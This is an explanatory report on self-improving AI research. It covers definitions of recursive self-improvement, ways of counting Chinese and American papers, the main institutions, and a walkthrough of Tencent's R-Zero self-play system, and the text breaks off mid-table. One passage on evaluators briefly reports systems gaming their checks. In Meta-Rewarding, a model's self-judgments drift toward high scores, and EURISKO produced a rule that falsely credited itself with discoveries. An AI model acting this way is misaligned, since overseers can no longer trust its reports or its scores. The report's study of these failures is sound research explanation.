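# Self-improving AI research in China and the United States: who does it, how much, and who leads

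## What counts as self-improving AI, and which institutions work on it

Self-improving AI research is the study of AI systems that make lasting changes to themselves, and of AI that does the work of building AI. Most of these systems have a large language model at their core. A harness of prompts, tools, memory and control software turns the model into an agent that can pursue a task over many steps. The agent can edit its own harness, write its own training data, or run experiments for the next model. Companies, universities and state-backed institutes in China and the United States all work on this, and any comparison of the two countries depends on what counts as self-improving AI.

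In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones, in a runaway process he called an intelligence explosion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Good to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system whose changes to itself increase its capacity to improve, not just its skill at tasks. Schmidhuber worked out the strictest version, the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the rewrite is beneficial, whereas most of today's systems test their changes instead of proving that they help.

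### The update rule

A survey from August, *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), puts self-improvement into one line:

x(t+1) = Imp(x(t))

Here x(t) is the complete state of the system at step t, and Imp, the improver, is whatever turns that state into the next one. The state has five parts: the model, the harness, the machinery that collects and prepares data, the trainer that turns data into new weights (the numbers inside a model), and the improver itself. Each step has four stages: the improver diagnoses what is holding the system back, proposes changes, evaluates them, and builds the successful ones into the system so that they persist. A step doesn't have to change every part. A change also doesn't have to improve the system immediately, since an improver can develop several versions in parallel and choose among them later.

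*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) adopts a definition in which a system improves itself when experience changes its stored knowledge, weights or harness so that it does later tasks of the same kind better or more cheaply. The change must last. If nothing carries over from one task to the next, the system's state x stays the same, so x(t+1) = x(t), and the system is static, however clever its answers.

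Recursive self-improvement (RSI) also requires Imp itself to change. If people write the improver and it never changes, two steps give x(2) = Imp(Imp(x(0))), which is the same procedure run twice. In RSI, the improver is part of the state, so the first step produces both a new system, x(1), and a new improver, Imp₁. The second step is then x(2) = Imp₁(x(1)).

A coding agent that writes itself a note after every failure and rereads its notes before the next task is improving itself, but not recursively, because a fixed rule determines when it writes a note and what the note contains. If the agent finds that its long notes do more harm than good and rewrites that rule, the self-improvement becomes recursive, because the agent has changed how it improves itself.

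A system can change itself without improving, and RSI in the full sense also requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement. To test this, one would give the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. Zhao Zhimin calls passing this test "ignition" in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an introduction to the field on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Zhao found many systems that improve themselves within fixed limits but, as of late September 2026, no adequate public evidence of ignition.

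### Where the boundary runs

Much work with "self" in its name falls outside these definitions. In Self-Refine, for example, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places such methods at the start of its roadmap to RSI, as refinement of an output, because the model itself is unchanged when it receives the next question. The paper classifies methods by what changes, regardless of whether the criticism came from the model or an outside tool. A method that saves the revised answer still counts as output refinement unless something reusable in the system also changes.

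Extra thinking time fails the same test. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the technology up to 21 November, points out that a model may well solve a hard problem by using more computation, but the model is unchanged afterwards. The survey also distinguishes cases where AI improves something other than itself. An AI system that generates candidate algorithms and keeps the fastest has done useful research, but its own abilities may not have changed.

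Loops that leave the model frozen and rewrite only the harness around it are harder to classify. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, notes that software researchers now use the term RSI for these too. Since the harness is part of the agent, lasting changes to it count as self-improvement under the update rule. They count as recursive only if the procedure that makes the changes can also be changed, and a paper's title is a poor guide to that. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* sensibly uses the term self-improvement only where the gain is measured against a control lineage, a parallel line of agents kept for comparison.

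A looser definition also counts cases where what improves is a whole research organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better AI that helps more. People can be part of this process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says explicitly that recursive improvement can come from researchers, agents, automated evaluators and computers working together, and does not require one AI to rewrite itself. It adds that growing use of AI in research does not prove that such a process is happening, because the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next.

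The choice between the strict and loose definitions affects any national comparison. The strict definition, which counts only programs that edit themselves, includes a university group with a small agent and a benchmark. It excludes a company whose agents write most of the training code for its next model, even though that company may be much closer to what Good had in mind. The comparison should therefore include both kinds of work under separate names. "Self-improvement" refers to systems that change themselves, and "AI R&D automation" refers to using AI to build AI.

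### What a system can change

The harness is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text and code. *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, explains that an agent that keeps forgetting the conditions of its experiments can improve its record-keeping, and one whose tool keeps failing can repair the interface. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes such changes systematically. According to *Dalek* (2026), an agent modifies its own code repository to produce descendants, an archive keeps them, and a coding benchmark checks each change. *Dalek* also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who compared automatic harness changes with extra computation on the same budget. The harness changes did not consistently perform better, and they transferred poorly to tasks outside the set used to develop them.

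Most accounts treat memory as part of the harness, and many self-evolving agents (agents that update themselves from their own experience) change little else. RSIAgent, for instance, explores an environment and builds up a memory of it without updating the model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe Memory-R1, which instead trains the weights so that the model makes better decisions about what to store and retrieve.

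A system can also produce its own training data. In self-play, a model sets problems for itself or a copy of itself and learns from the results. R-Zero alternately trains a "Challenger" that writes problems and a "Solver" that works on them. Absolute Zero generates reasoning tasks and verifies them by running code, so it doesn't need human answers.

Models are usually trained on data of this kind. STaR, an early method, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, filters the attempts, and trains the model on those that pass. In a much newer and more direct method, the model edits its own weights. Huxiu's November survey reports that one such method, Self-Rewriting, raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points over eight successive rounds. Smaller models did not improve or got worse.

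The research process is the broadest target. In AIDE², for example, an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner agent that does research, and keeps only the changes that hold up on benchmarks not used in the search. It found seven improvements in eight days without human intervention. The outer agent is Imp here, so improving the inner agent does not by itself show that the outer agent has become better at its job.

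Some systems can modify the component that makes the improvements. STOP, from 2023, starts with a program that improves other programs and then applies that program to itself. Average performance rose over the iterations when GPT-4 was the underlying model but fell with weaker models. The later Hyperagents combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it into one editable program, so the modification procedure can also be changed.

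Designers mostly keep the evaluator out of the system's reach. The evaluator is whatever decides that a change is an improvement, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Zhao gives two cases that explain why. In Meta-Rewarding, a model judged answers and also its own judgments, which drifted towards high scores. EURISKO, a 1981 program that invented its own rules of thumb, produced a rule that falsely listed itself among the contributors to discoveries. Optimisation exploits the gap between a measure and the thing it is meant to measure, and a system that controls both can widen that gap. Reliable checking is also expensive. RSI Tax, a study cited in Huxiu's November survey, found that verification made up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost.

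### The five-level scale

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues, proposes a scale for how much of the work of improving an AI system people still do, which cannot be inferred from which part of the system changes. The paper first appeared on 10 September 2026, and they revised it five days later. ifanr lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the institutions of its 35 authors. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, part of their motive is that each new generation of models costs more to develop, and systems that direct their own development might contain that cost.

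The levels range from AI that carries out work people direct to AI that designs the process. The right-hand column below gives an example of each level, using an imaginary coding agent.

| Level | What the AI takes over | An imaginary coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | Engineers pick the method and the data, and the agent runs the training |
| 2 | Finding its weak spots and deciding how to fix them | The agent notices that it fails on database code and rewrites one of its tools |
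| 3 | Deciding what experience it needs next | The agent sets itself a thousand database exercises |
| 4 | Turning feedback from real use into lasting changes | Users keep rejecting a type of patch, and the agent permanently changes how it writes them |
| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process itself | The agent replaces its procedure for finding and testing fixes, and its successors inherit the new one |

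Duan and colleagues then placed 491 existing papers on the scale. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), 75.4% of them (about 370) were at levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% (about 29) were at level 5. That leaves about 92 at levels 3 and 4. So in three quarters of these papers, the AI either executes a human design or chooses its own fixes, while people still decide what it learns from and how the whole procedure works.

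The 29 or so papers at level 5 need careful reading, because the scale measures who controls the process and gives little information about how well it works. Duan and colleagues make this distinction themselves, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) summarises it. "Structural L5" means that a system has changed its improvement mechanism and that later versions inherit and reuse the change. "Effective L5" means that an independent assessment has shown the successors to be better on comparable budgets. A small program that rewrites its own search routine on a single benchmark could meet the structural condition but fall far short of the effective one. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem.

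Even at level 5 of the paper's scale, people can still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. The scale does not measure speed, which is what some AI companies worry about most. OpenAI's risk framework, for example, lists as one warning sign a sustained pace at which new model generations take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. A laboratory with enough level 2 agents could reach that pace.

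The percentages reflect how Duan and colleagues selected and classified 491 published papers, so they exclude work that companies keep private.

Other papers use different scales, so the same level number can mean different things. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* places a system that rewrites its own improver at level 4 if it can do so only within one limited domain, and at level 5 if it can do so across many. Duan and colleagues would put both at level 5. For robots, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes a separate framework of recursive self-improvement, because trial and error in the physical world is costly and risky and can harm people nearby. From here on, all levels refer to the scale of Duan and colleagues.

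### The institutions

Of the institutions doing this research, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua are public universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute founded in 2020. The institutions below, which come up most often in comparisons of the two countries, differ a good deal in who funds them and what they have reason to publish.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018 with backing from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. It develops models, datasets and training software, and gives much of this away. In Geopolitechs' interview *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang describes an approach to AI that should work with any type of data, but says this is still a belief that needs testing. People often confuse BAAI with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI),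 a separate state-backed institute that the computer scientist Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Tencent, founded in Shenzhen in 1998, runs the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest video game businesses, which fund its AI research. It has several research groups besides the team behind its Hunyuan models. One of them, Youtu Lab, worked with Tsinghua and other universities on *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how chatbots might become agents that keep a memory, work persistently and improve themselves.

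ByteDance is the company behind Douyin and TikTok. Zhang Yiming founded it in Beijing in 2012, and most of its revenue comes from advertising. Its Seed team, formed in 2023, builds the models for the Doubao chatbot and does the company's basic AI research. The team has staff in China, Singapore and the United States.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) is a public university that opened in 1963 and relies largely on Hong Kong government funding. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen is a separate institution in mainland China. CUHK and Shenzhen University set it up in 2014 with support from the Shenzhen city government, and it has its own campus, staff and budget. Researchers at both do academic work on AI, often with companies, and the two are easy to confuse in author lists.

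In the United States, the main institutions are companies. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Amazon and Google were among its largest early investors. Anthropic develops the Claude models and publishes research on AI safety, including studies in which Claude carries out the experiments.

OpenAI, best known for ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise the money needed for large models, with Microsoft as the main early investor. The company has said it aims to automate its own research.

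Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which makes it harder to classify in a comparison of China and the United States. DeepMind was founded there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its Californian research group, in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funds the merged lab. Its work includes the Gemini models and AI for mathematics and the natural sciences.

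Meta, founded in 2004 as Facebook, funds its research with advertising revenue from its social networks. In 2013 it opened a research laboratory, FAIR, which built its reputation by publishing its work openly. In 2025 it brought its AI teams together under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs. For several years Meta was the most prominent American company to release large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

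## How many papers come from each country, and how to count them

Most of these institutions publish papers, so counting papers is an obvious way to compare China and the United States. Several organisations do this for AI research as a whole. Their results range from a three-to-one Chinese lead to a tie, because they define an AI paper differently and divide credit differently when a paper's authors work in different countries. Nobody appears to have published such a count for self-improvement research.

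### All AI papers

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports the widest gap between the two countries. It uses figures that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws from OpenAlex, a free database of more than 245 million research publications. Mainland China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. China first matched the American share in 2005–06, but its own share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, and most of the present gap has opened since 2020. Because the world total is growing, the fall in the American share does not mean that Americans write fewer papers. The 2025 figures are provisional because OpenAlex takes time to index papers from the end of a year.

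Hung uses fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among countries according to their share of its authors. If a paper has four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution, the United States gets 4/6 of a paper, and China and France get 1/6 each. Whole counting would give each country one paper, so the United States would get the same credit as China instead of four times as much.

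Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics that also uses OpenAlex, uses whole counting. For 2024 it gives China 17.8% of AI papers and the United States 7.3%. Both figures are far below Hung's, mainly because of missing data. OpenAlex often has no country recorded for a paper, and the AI Index keeps these papers in the total as "unknown", a category that reached 39.3% in 2024. Without it, China would have about 29% and the United States about 12%, assuming the unknown papers are spread across countries like the rest. Hung's shares exclude such papers and cover only the roughly 51% of AI papers in OpenAlex that have a recorded affiliation.

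*U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, by Poleg, gives a third count from the same database. It also uses whole counting but includes only articles with at least one known country. In 2025 China appeared on roughly twice as many of these articles as the United States. All three counts put China's volume at two to three times that of the United States. But volume is a weak sign of leadership, since India's share in the AI Index's count is 7.6%, slightly more than the United States'.

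The definition of an AI paper can affect the totals more than the counting rule does. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports 273,900 AI publications from China alone in 2024, while the AI Index found about 258,000 worldwide. Yicai's figure comes from a white paper on the use of AI in science by two Shanghai institutions and a research arm of the publisher Springer Nature. The AI Index counts only English-language computer science papers. Hung's data include a paper on computer vision or language processing only if OpenAlex also files it under AI or machine learning.

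### Papers at a leading conference

Most self-improvement research concerns language models and reinforcement learning, so papers from the big machine learning conferences match it more closely than a database of everything labeled AI. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes an analysis that spread widely on social media, in which the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy examined the 5,000 or more papers accepted at one of these conferences, the April 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

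The chart that people shared gave every institution one full credit for each paper it appeared on. Among the 50 institutions with the most credits, mainland China had about 44%, the United States about 32% and Hong Kong 7.7%. Under this rule, a paper from four Chinese universities and one American university adds four to China's total and one to America's, so countries whose institutions often write papers together get higher totals. Lopushanskyy also did a count that split one credit per paper among its institutions, which gave China 28.1% of the total and the United States 28.3%.

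The counting rule does not explain the whole difference. The 44% covers only the top 50 institutions, while the 28.1% covers all of them, and limiting the count to the top 50 favors a country whose papers come from a few very large universities. Tsinghua University led both institutional rankings the newspaper describes, with 332 papers when every affiliation counts and 174 when only the lead author's institution counts.

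Each country's share also depends on the type of paper. ICLR accepts most papers as posters and selects about 4% for a talk. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of the author affiliations on posters and 30% on talks, while American institutions had about 30% on posters and 40% on talks. AI World took these affiliations from the papers. For NeurIPS 2025, an earlier conference, it used the details authors entered when registering on the submission site, so its results for the two conferences are not strictly comparable.

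### Highly cited papers

Influential papers are usually identified by their citations. Hung calls a paper "high-impact" if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. China had about 48% of high-impact papers in 2025 and the United States 13–14%. These are shares of the total for 11 countries and the European Union, which counts France, Germany and Spain both separately and within the EU. China had about 38% of all papers in the same group, so its papers reached the top quarter more often than the group's average. Poleg also finds China ahead in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, which counts only the top 10% of papers by citations in their field and year. Its data end in 2022 because papers need time to collect citations.

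In the AI Index, China leads the United States by about 2.4 to one in papers and 1.6 to one in citations, but the United States leads among the most-cited papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 list American institutions and 41 list Chinese ones. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33.

| What is counted | Source and year | Counting rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | Hung, 2025 | Fractional | 35.9% | 12.0% |
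| All AI papers, including those of unknown origin | Stanford HAI, 2024 | Whole | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| AI articles of known origin | Poleg, 2025 | Whole | About twice the US share | |
| ICLR papers, top 50 institutions | South China Morning Post, 2026 | One credit per institution | 44% | 32% |
| ICLR papers, all institutions | South China Morning Post, 2026 | Fractional | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| ICLR talks | AI World, 2026 | Share of affiliations | 30% | 40% |
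| Top quarter by citations, 12 countries and blocs | Hung, 2025 | Fractional | 48% | 13–14% |
| Citations of AI papers | Stanford HAI, 2024 | Whole | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 most-cited papers | Stanford HAI, 2024 | Whole | 41 papers | 46 papers |

Hung warns against treating citations as a measure of quality, because they also depend on the size of a country's research community and whom its members cite. A large community that cites its own work will get many papers into the top quarter, since that threshold is low. This may partly explain why the results for the top quarter and the top 100 differ, but the top 100 is also so small that a few papers can change the order of countries.

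### Self-improvement papers

The most useful starting point for counting self-improvement papers is *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu. It covers 1,250 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2024 and 2026. Chen and colleagues first searched for seven topics, including self-modifying agents, self-rewarding training and automated AI research, and kept 871 papers after removing irrelevant results. They then added 379 papers on subjects the first search largely missed, such as evaluators and self-play without human data.

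The survey sorts the papers by what the system improves. Its categories are broader than the definition of self-improvement as a lasting change, so the right-hand column shows how closely each category fits that definition.

| Category | Papers | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement during use | 393 | Partly. Lasting changes to a harness, skills or memory fit, but revising a single answer does not |
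| Improvement through training | 340 | Mostly, since the model's weights change |
| Evaluators | 318 | Only where the evaluator belongs to a loop that changes the system |
| AI that does AI research | 139 | This is AI R&D automation |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | No, these papers study the subject without building such a system |

A national count could therefore differ greatly depending on which rows it includes. A country whose researchers write mostly about answer revision and evaluators might have the larger share of the 1,250 papers but the smaller share of those about systems that change themselves.

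The field is also young. Researchers posted 74% of the papers in 2026, and the number of papers in the original search grew from fewer than ten per quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Any count will soon be out of date, and citation counts don't yet show which papers are important, because the median paper is only months old.

Chen and colleagues describe the collection as a sample. They capped the number of results from each search, which favours recent and busy topics. One person checked the automatic sorting, and about 54 of the 379 added papers are only loosely related to the topic. Work inside companies appears only if the companies publish it, and the survey notes that this hides the most advanced part of the field. The search terms, sorting rules and category of every paper are public, so others can correct the list and add a column for country.

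Filling in that column is hard because OpenAlex lacks affiliations for much of the AI literature, so a careful count would require reading them off the papers. COMET (2026) is an open dataset of author affiliations for all arXiv papers up to December 2025. The affiliations were extracted with a language model and then matched to an international register of research organisations. But about 925 of the survey's 1,250 papers date from 2026, so COMET could cover at most about 325.

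A random sample would take less work. If a country had half the papers, a random sample of 100 would estimate its share to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Sampling 400 of the 1,250 papers would reduce the margin to about 4 points. With only 15 papers, the margin would be about 25 points, so the estimate could easily be 30% or 70% when the true share was 50%.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contains another possible list, a chart of representative systems of each type. Its definition is stricter than that of Chen and colleagues. It requires that an agent change because of its own experience, that the change persist and affect its behaviour, and that the agent do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. The systems in the chart are therefore closer to self-improvement as the update rule defines it. However, Gao and colleagues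 chose them as examples, so a count by authors' country would partly reflect which work they knew and found instructive. It would also miss most of the work from 2026. Neither survey can be used as it stands to calculate each country's share of papers.

The general statistics give only a rough idea of what a proper count might find. Self-improvement papers are much more like the papers at ICLR than the full range of AI publications in OpenAlex, so a three-to-one gap in China's favour would be surprising. The two countries' totals are probably closer to equal, with China ahead under counting rules that give more credit to papers with many co-authoring institutions. This is a guess based on a neighbouring field, and a specialised topic can easily differ from the conference average.

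### One paper under six rules

The robotics paper *Who Improves the Robot?* shows how much the counting rule can matter. It has 30 authors at 16 institutions. Eight of the institutions are American: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Stanford, MIT, Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Four are Chinese: Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tongji University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the electronics company Xiaomi. Two are in Singapore, one is in Japan and one is in Germany.

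Fractional counting has two common forms, which are easy to confuse:

- By institution, a country with n of the paper's N institutions gets n/N.
- By author, each of the A authors carries 1/A of the paper. An author with several affiliations divides that amount equally among them, and each country gets the sum of its pieces.

Nine of the 30 authors work only at Shanghai Jiao Tong, three are at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tongji and Xiaomi have one each. Another author, Shangding Gu, lists both Shanghai Jiao Tong and Berkeley and counts as half for each country. China therefore has 14.5 authors, the United States 11.5 and the other countries 4.

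| Rule | China | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's institution | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole counting | 1 paper | 1 paper | 1 each for Singapore, Japan and Germany |
| One credit per institution | 4 credits | 8 credits | 4 credits |
| Fractional, by institution | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Fractional, by author | 48.3% | 38.3% | 13.3% |
| Corresponding authors only | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

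The United States gets twice China's share of the paper when credit is split equally among the 16 institutions, but China leads when it is split equally among the 30 authors. The results differ because Shanghai Jiao Tong, with more than nine authors, counts for the same one-sixteenth as Nvidia, with one, when credit is split by institution. Neither method measures who did the most work. Even when credit is split by author, someone who ran every experiment gets the same one-thirtieth as someone who commented on a draft.

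Small decisions can also change which country leads when counting by author. The title page lists two of the Shanghai Jiao Tong authors as interns there and does not name a home institution for either. If both were students at American universities and were counted there instead, the United States would lead by 13.5 authors to 12.5.

Some of these differences cancel out over thousands of papers, but only if they are random. If Chinese universities often supplied large teams and added one or two co-authors from each of several American institutions, counting by institution would consistently favour the United States, and a bigger sample would not fix it. Counting by institution is also easy to confuse with counting by author. In Hung's description, institutions share the credit equally, but the worked example divides the paper by author.

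Crediting only the first author's institution avoids fractions but depends on the order of names. The survey by Gao and colleagues lists its fifteen joint first authors alphabetically. Gao, at Tsinghua, comes just before Geng, at Princeton, so China would get credit for the whole paper, although eight of the survey's institutions are American, four are in mainland China, two are in Hong Kong, and one each is in Australia and Britain.

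The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), whose figures cover all of science and not just AI, uses different counting rules for different purposes. *S&E publications, by selected country* (2026) counts total output fractionally, with credit in proportion to a country's authors, as the *Technical Appendix* explains. *S&E publications in the top 1% most-cited journal articles* (2026) uses whole counting. Both choices are defensible, since the first measures how much a country produces and the second how often it takes part in leading work. But a reader who compares the two charts could mistake an effect of the counting rules for a difference between the quantity and quality of a country's research.

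Fractional counting by author is probably the best main measure for self-improvement papers, because they often have long author lists and a single coauthor from another country shouldn't count as much as a whole team. Publishing the whole count beside it would show how much of its work each country does with others.

### Deciding which country an author belongs to

All of these rules assume that every author can be assigned to a country, but affiliations often leave the country unclear. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, for example, one of the three authors is at the Illinois Institute of Technology, but the other two list only organisations, DeepGrounding and AlphaAvatar, with no location.

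Multinational companies are the most common problem in assigning papers to countries. Tencent's Seattle laboratory developed the self-play system R-Zero with American universities, and ByteDance's Seed team has staff in three countries. The Seattle laboratory's work counts as American by location and Chinese by ownership. Location shows where the researchers live and which country's universities and labour market the laboratory draws on. The owner controls the results and can build them into its products.

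Research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters is British by location and American by ownership. Counting by location would exclude it from a comparison of only China and the United States, which would be strange given that the laboratory builds Gemini. But anyone who counts London's work as American because Alphabet pays for it should also count Tencent's Seattle work as Chinese, since choosing the rule case by case can produce almost any answer. Ownership is the better rule for judging which companies lead, and location is better for judging which country has the stronger research base.

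Papers often omit the information needed to apply a location rule. The robot paper gives no city for its four authors at Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The tally above places all four in the United States because the companies are American, so part of the tally is an unlabeled count by ownership. If Google's two authors worked in London, the American total would fall from 11.5 authors to 9.5. A good dataset would record the city, if given, and the parent company's country in separate columns.

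Counting Hong Kong as part of China can change which country ranks first. Hung's figures for China exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan because OpenAlex uses international country codes that list them separately. The AI Index also lists Hong Kong separately and finds its institutions on 15 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. Adding these to China's 41 would count papers with authors in both places twice, so the combined total is between 41 and 56. It passes America's 46 if more than five of the Hong Kong papers have no mainland author. At ICLR, mainland China and Hong Kong together have just over half of the top 50 institutions' credits.

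The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), one of the institutions behind the survey by Gao and colleagues, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, are both in mainland China despite their names. Software that matches institutions by name could easily count either under Hong Kong. The safest practice is to list Hong Kong separately and give the Chinese total with and without it.

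A researcher's nationality may differ from the country of their institution. A Paulson Institute study, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the United States has been good at keeping the Chinese researchers it already has, though more Chinese researchers now seem to stay in China from the start. These figures show how much American AI research depends on people who trained in China, but research done at Stanford still uses Stanford's money and computers, wherever the researchers come from.

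Some people reacted to the ICLR chart by adding Chinese-American researchers, and even Singapore, to China's total. One entrepreneur joked that AI research was "basically a Chinese racket". Such a count confuses ancestry with country. Citizenship can't be determined from an author's name, and a Chinese-American born in California may have no working connection with China. The country where someone took a first degree can be measured and is useful for studying talent, but it belongs in a separate table.

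Some of the best-known work comes from neither country. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, comes from researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada, and at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Whole counting gives Canada and Japan one paper each. A table with columns only for China and the United States would omit this paper, one of the field's main results.

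## What Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies have built

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play system from Tencent's Seattle laboratory that trains two models, which start as copies of one language model, on mathematics. The Challenger writes the problems and the Solver answers them, so people supply neither problems nor answers. Many similar systems check answers by running code, which limits them to tasks that a program can check. R-Zero instead takes a vote among the Solver's own answers. Huang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2026.

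### One round of R-Zero

The two copies take turns to train, and each round has five steps:

1. The Challenger writes a batch of problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's weights don't change during this step.
2. A scoring program gives the Challenger a high reward for problems on which the Solver's answers disagree, and training makes the Challenger more likely to write such problems.
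3. The Challenger stops training and writes 8,000 new problems. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official answer.
4. The program keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the official one.
5. The Solver trains on the problems that remain. An answer earns 1 if it matches the official answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The next round starts with the new, stronger Solver, so the Challenger has to find harder problems. Both copies learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In each round, the Challenger trains for five steps and the Solver for fifteen.

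The Challenger's reward for a problem is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − c/B)

Here p is the share of the Solver's ten answers that match the most common one. B is the number of problems in the batch, and c is the number of problems in the same cluster of similarly worded ones, including the problem itself. The last term stops the Challenger from writing one good problem over and over. A problem in the wrong format gets no reward.

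Suppose that six of the Solver's ten answers to a problem are 42. Then p is 0.6, and the first part of the formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the problem is one of 16 similar ones in a batch of 128, the penalty is 16/128 = 0.125, and the reward is 0.675. If all ten answers were 42, p would be 1 and the reward would be 0, because the Solver has nothing to learn from a problem it always answers the same way. If the most common answer appeared only twice, the reward would be 0.4 before the penalty. Step 4 would later remove such a problem, because answers that scattered often mean that the question is ambiguous or the official answer is wrong.

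The reward is highest at p = ½ because the Solver's scores vary most there. Each answer earns either 1 or 0, so the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier theory in which this variance sets a minimum for the distance between the current Solver and an ideal one, so problems with high variance leave the most room for improvement.

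But p measures agreement, not correctness. If six answers are 42 and the right answer is 45, training rewards the Solver for answering 42.

### What R-Zero gained

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on four small base models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two OctoThinker models derived from Meta's Llama. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. The "untrained Challenger" column is a control in which the Solver trained on problems from a Challenger that had not learned to look for disagreement.

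| Base model | Mathematics: before | Mathematics: untrained Challenger | Mathematics: R-Zero | General reasoning: before | General reasoning: R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 23.0 |

Every model improved, and the mathematics problems also helped with general reasoning. The 4B model's mathematics gain is 6.49 points in the paper's abstract but 7.36 when averaged from its scores on the individual benchmarks, a difference that doesn't affect the conclusion.

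In the control, problems from an untrained Challenger produced 3.5 of the 5.1 points that the 8B Qwen model gained in mathematics. Most of that gain therefore came from practising on self-written problems of any kind, and the contest between the two copies added fairly little. For the other three models, the trained Challenger accounted for about two thirds of the gain or more.

R-Zero also did almost as well as training on human data. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on problems with human-supplied answers, its mathematics average was only 0.6 points higher than with R-Zero. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human data scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human data alone.

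### What happens to the answers over the rounds

As the Challenger's problems get harder, the Solver's majority vote is wrong more often. Huang and colleagues measured this twice using a stronger model as the judge, first OpenAI's GPT-4o and then Google's Gemini. The table shows the results for the 4B model.

| Round | Official answers correct, judged by GPT-4o | Official answers correct, judged by Gemini | Mathematics average |
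|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
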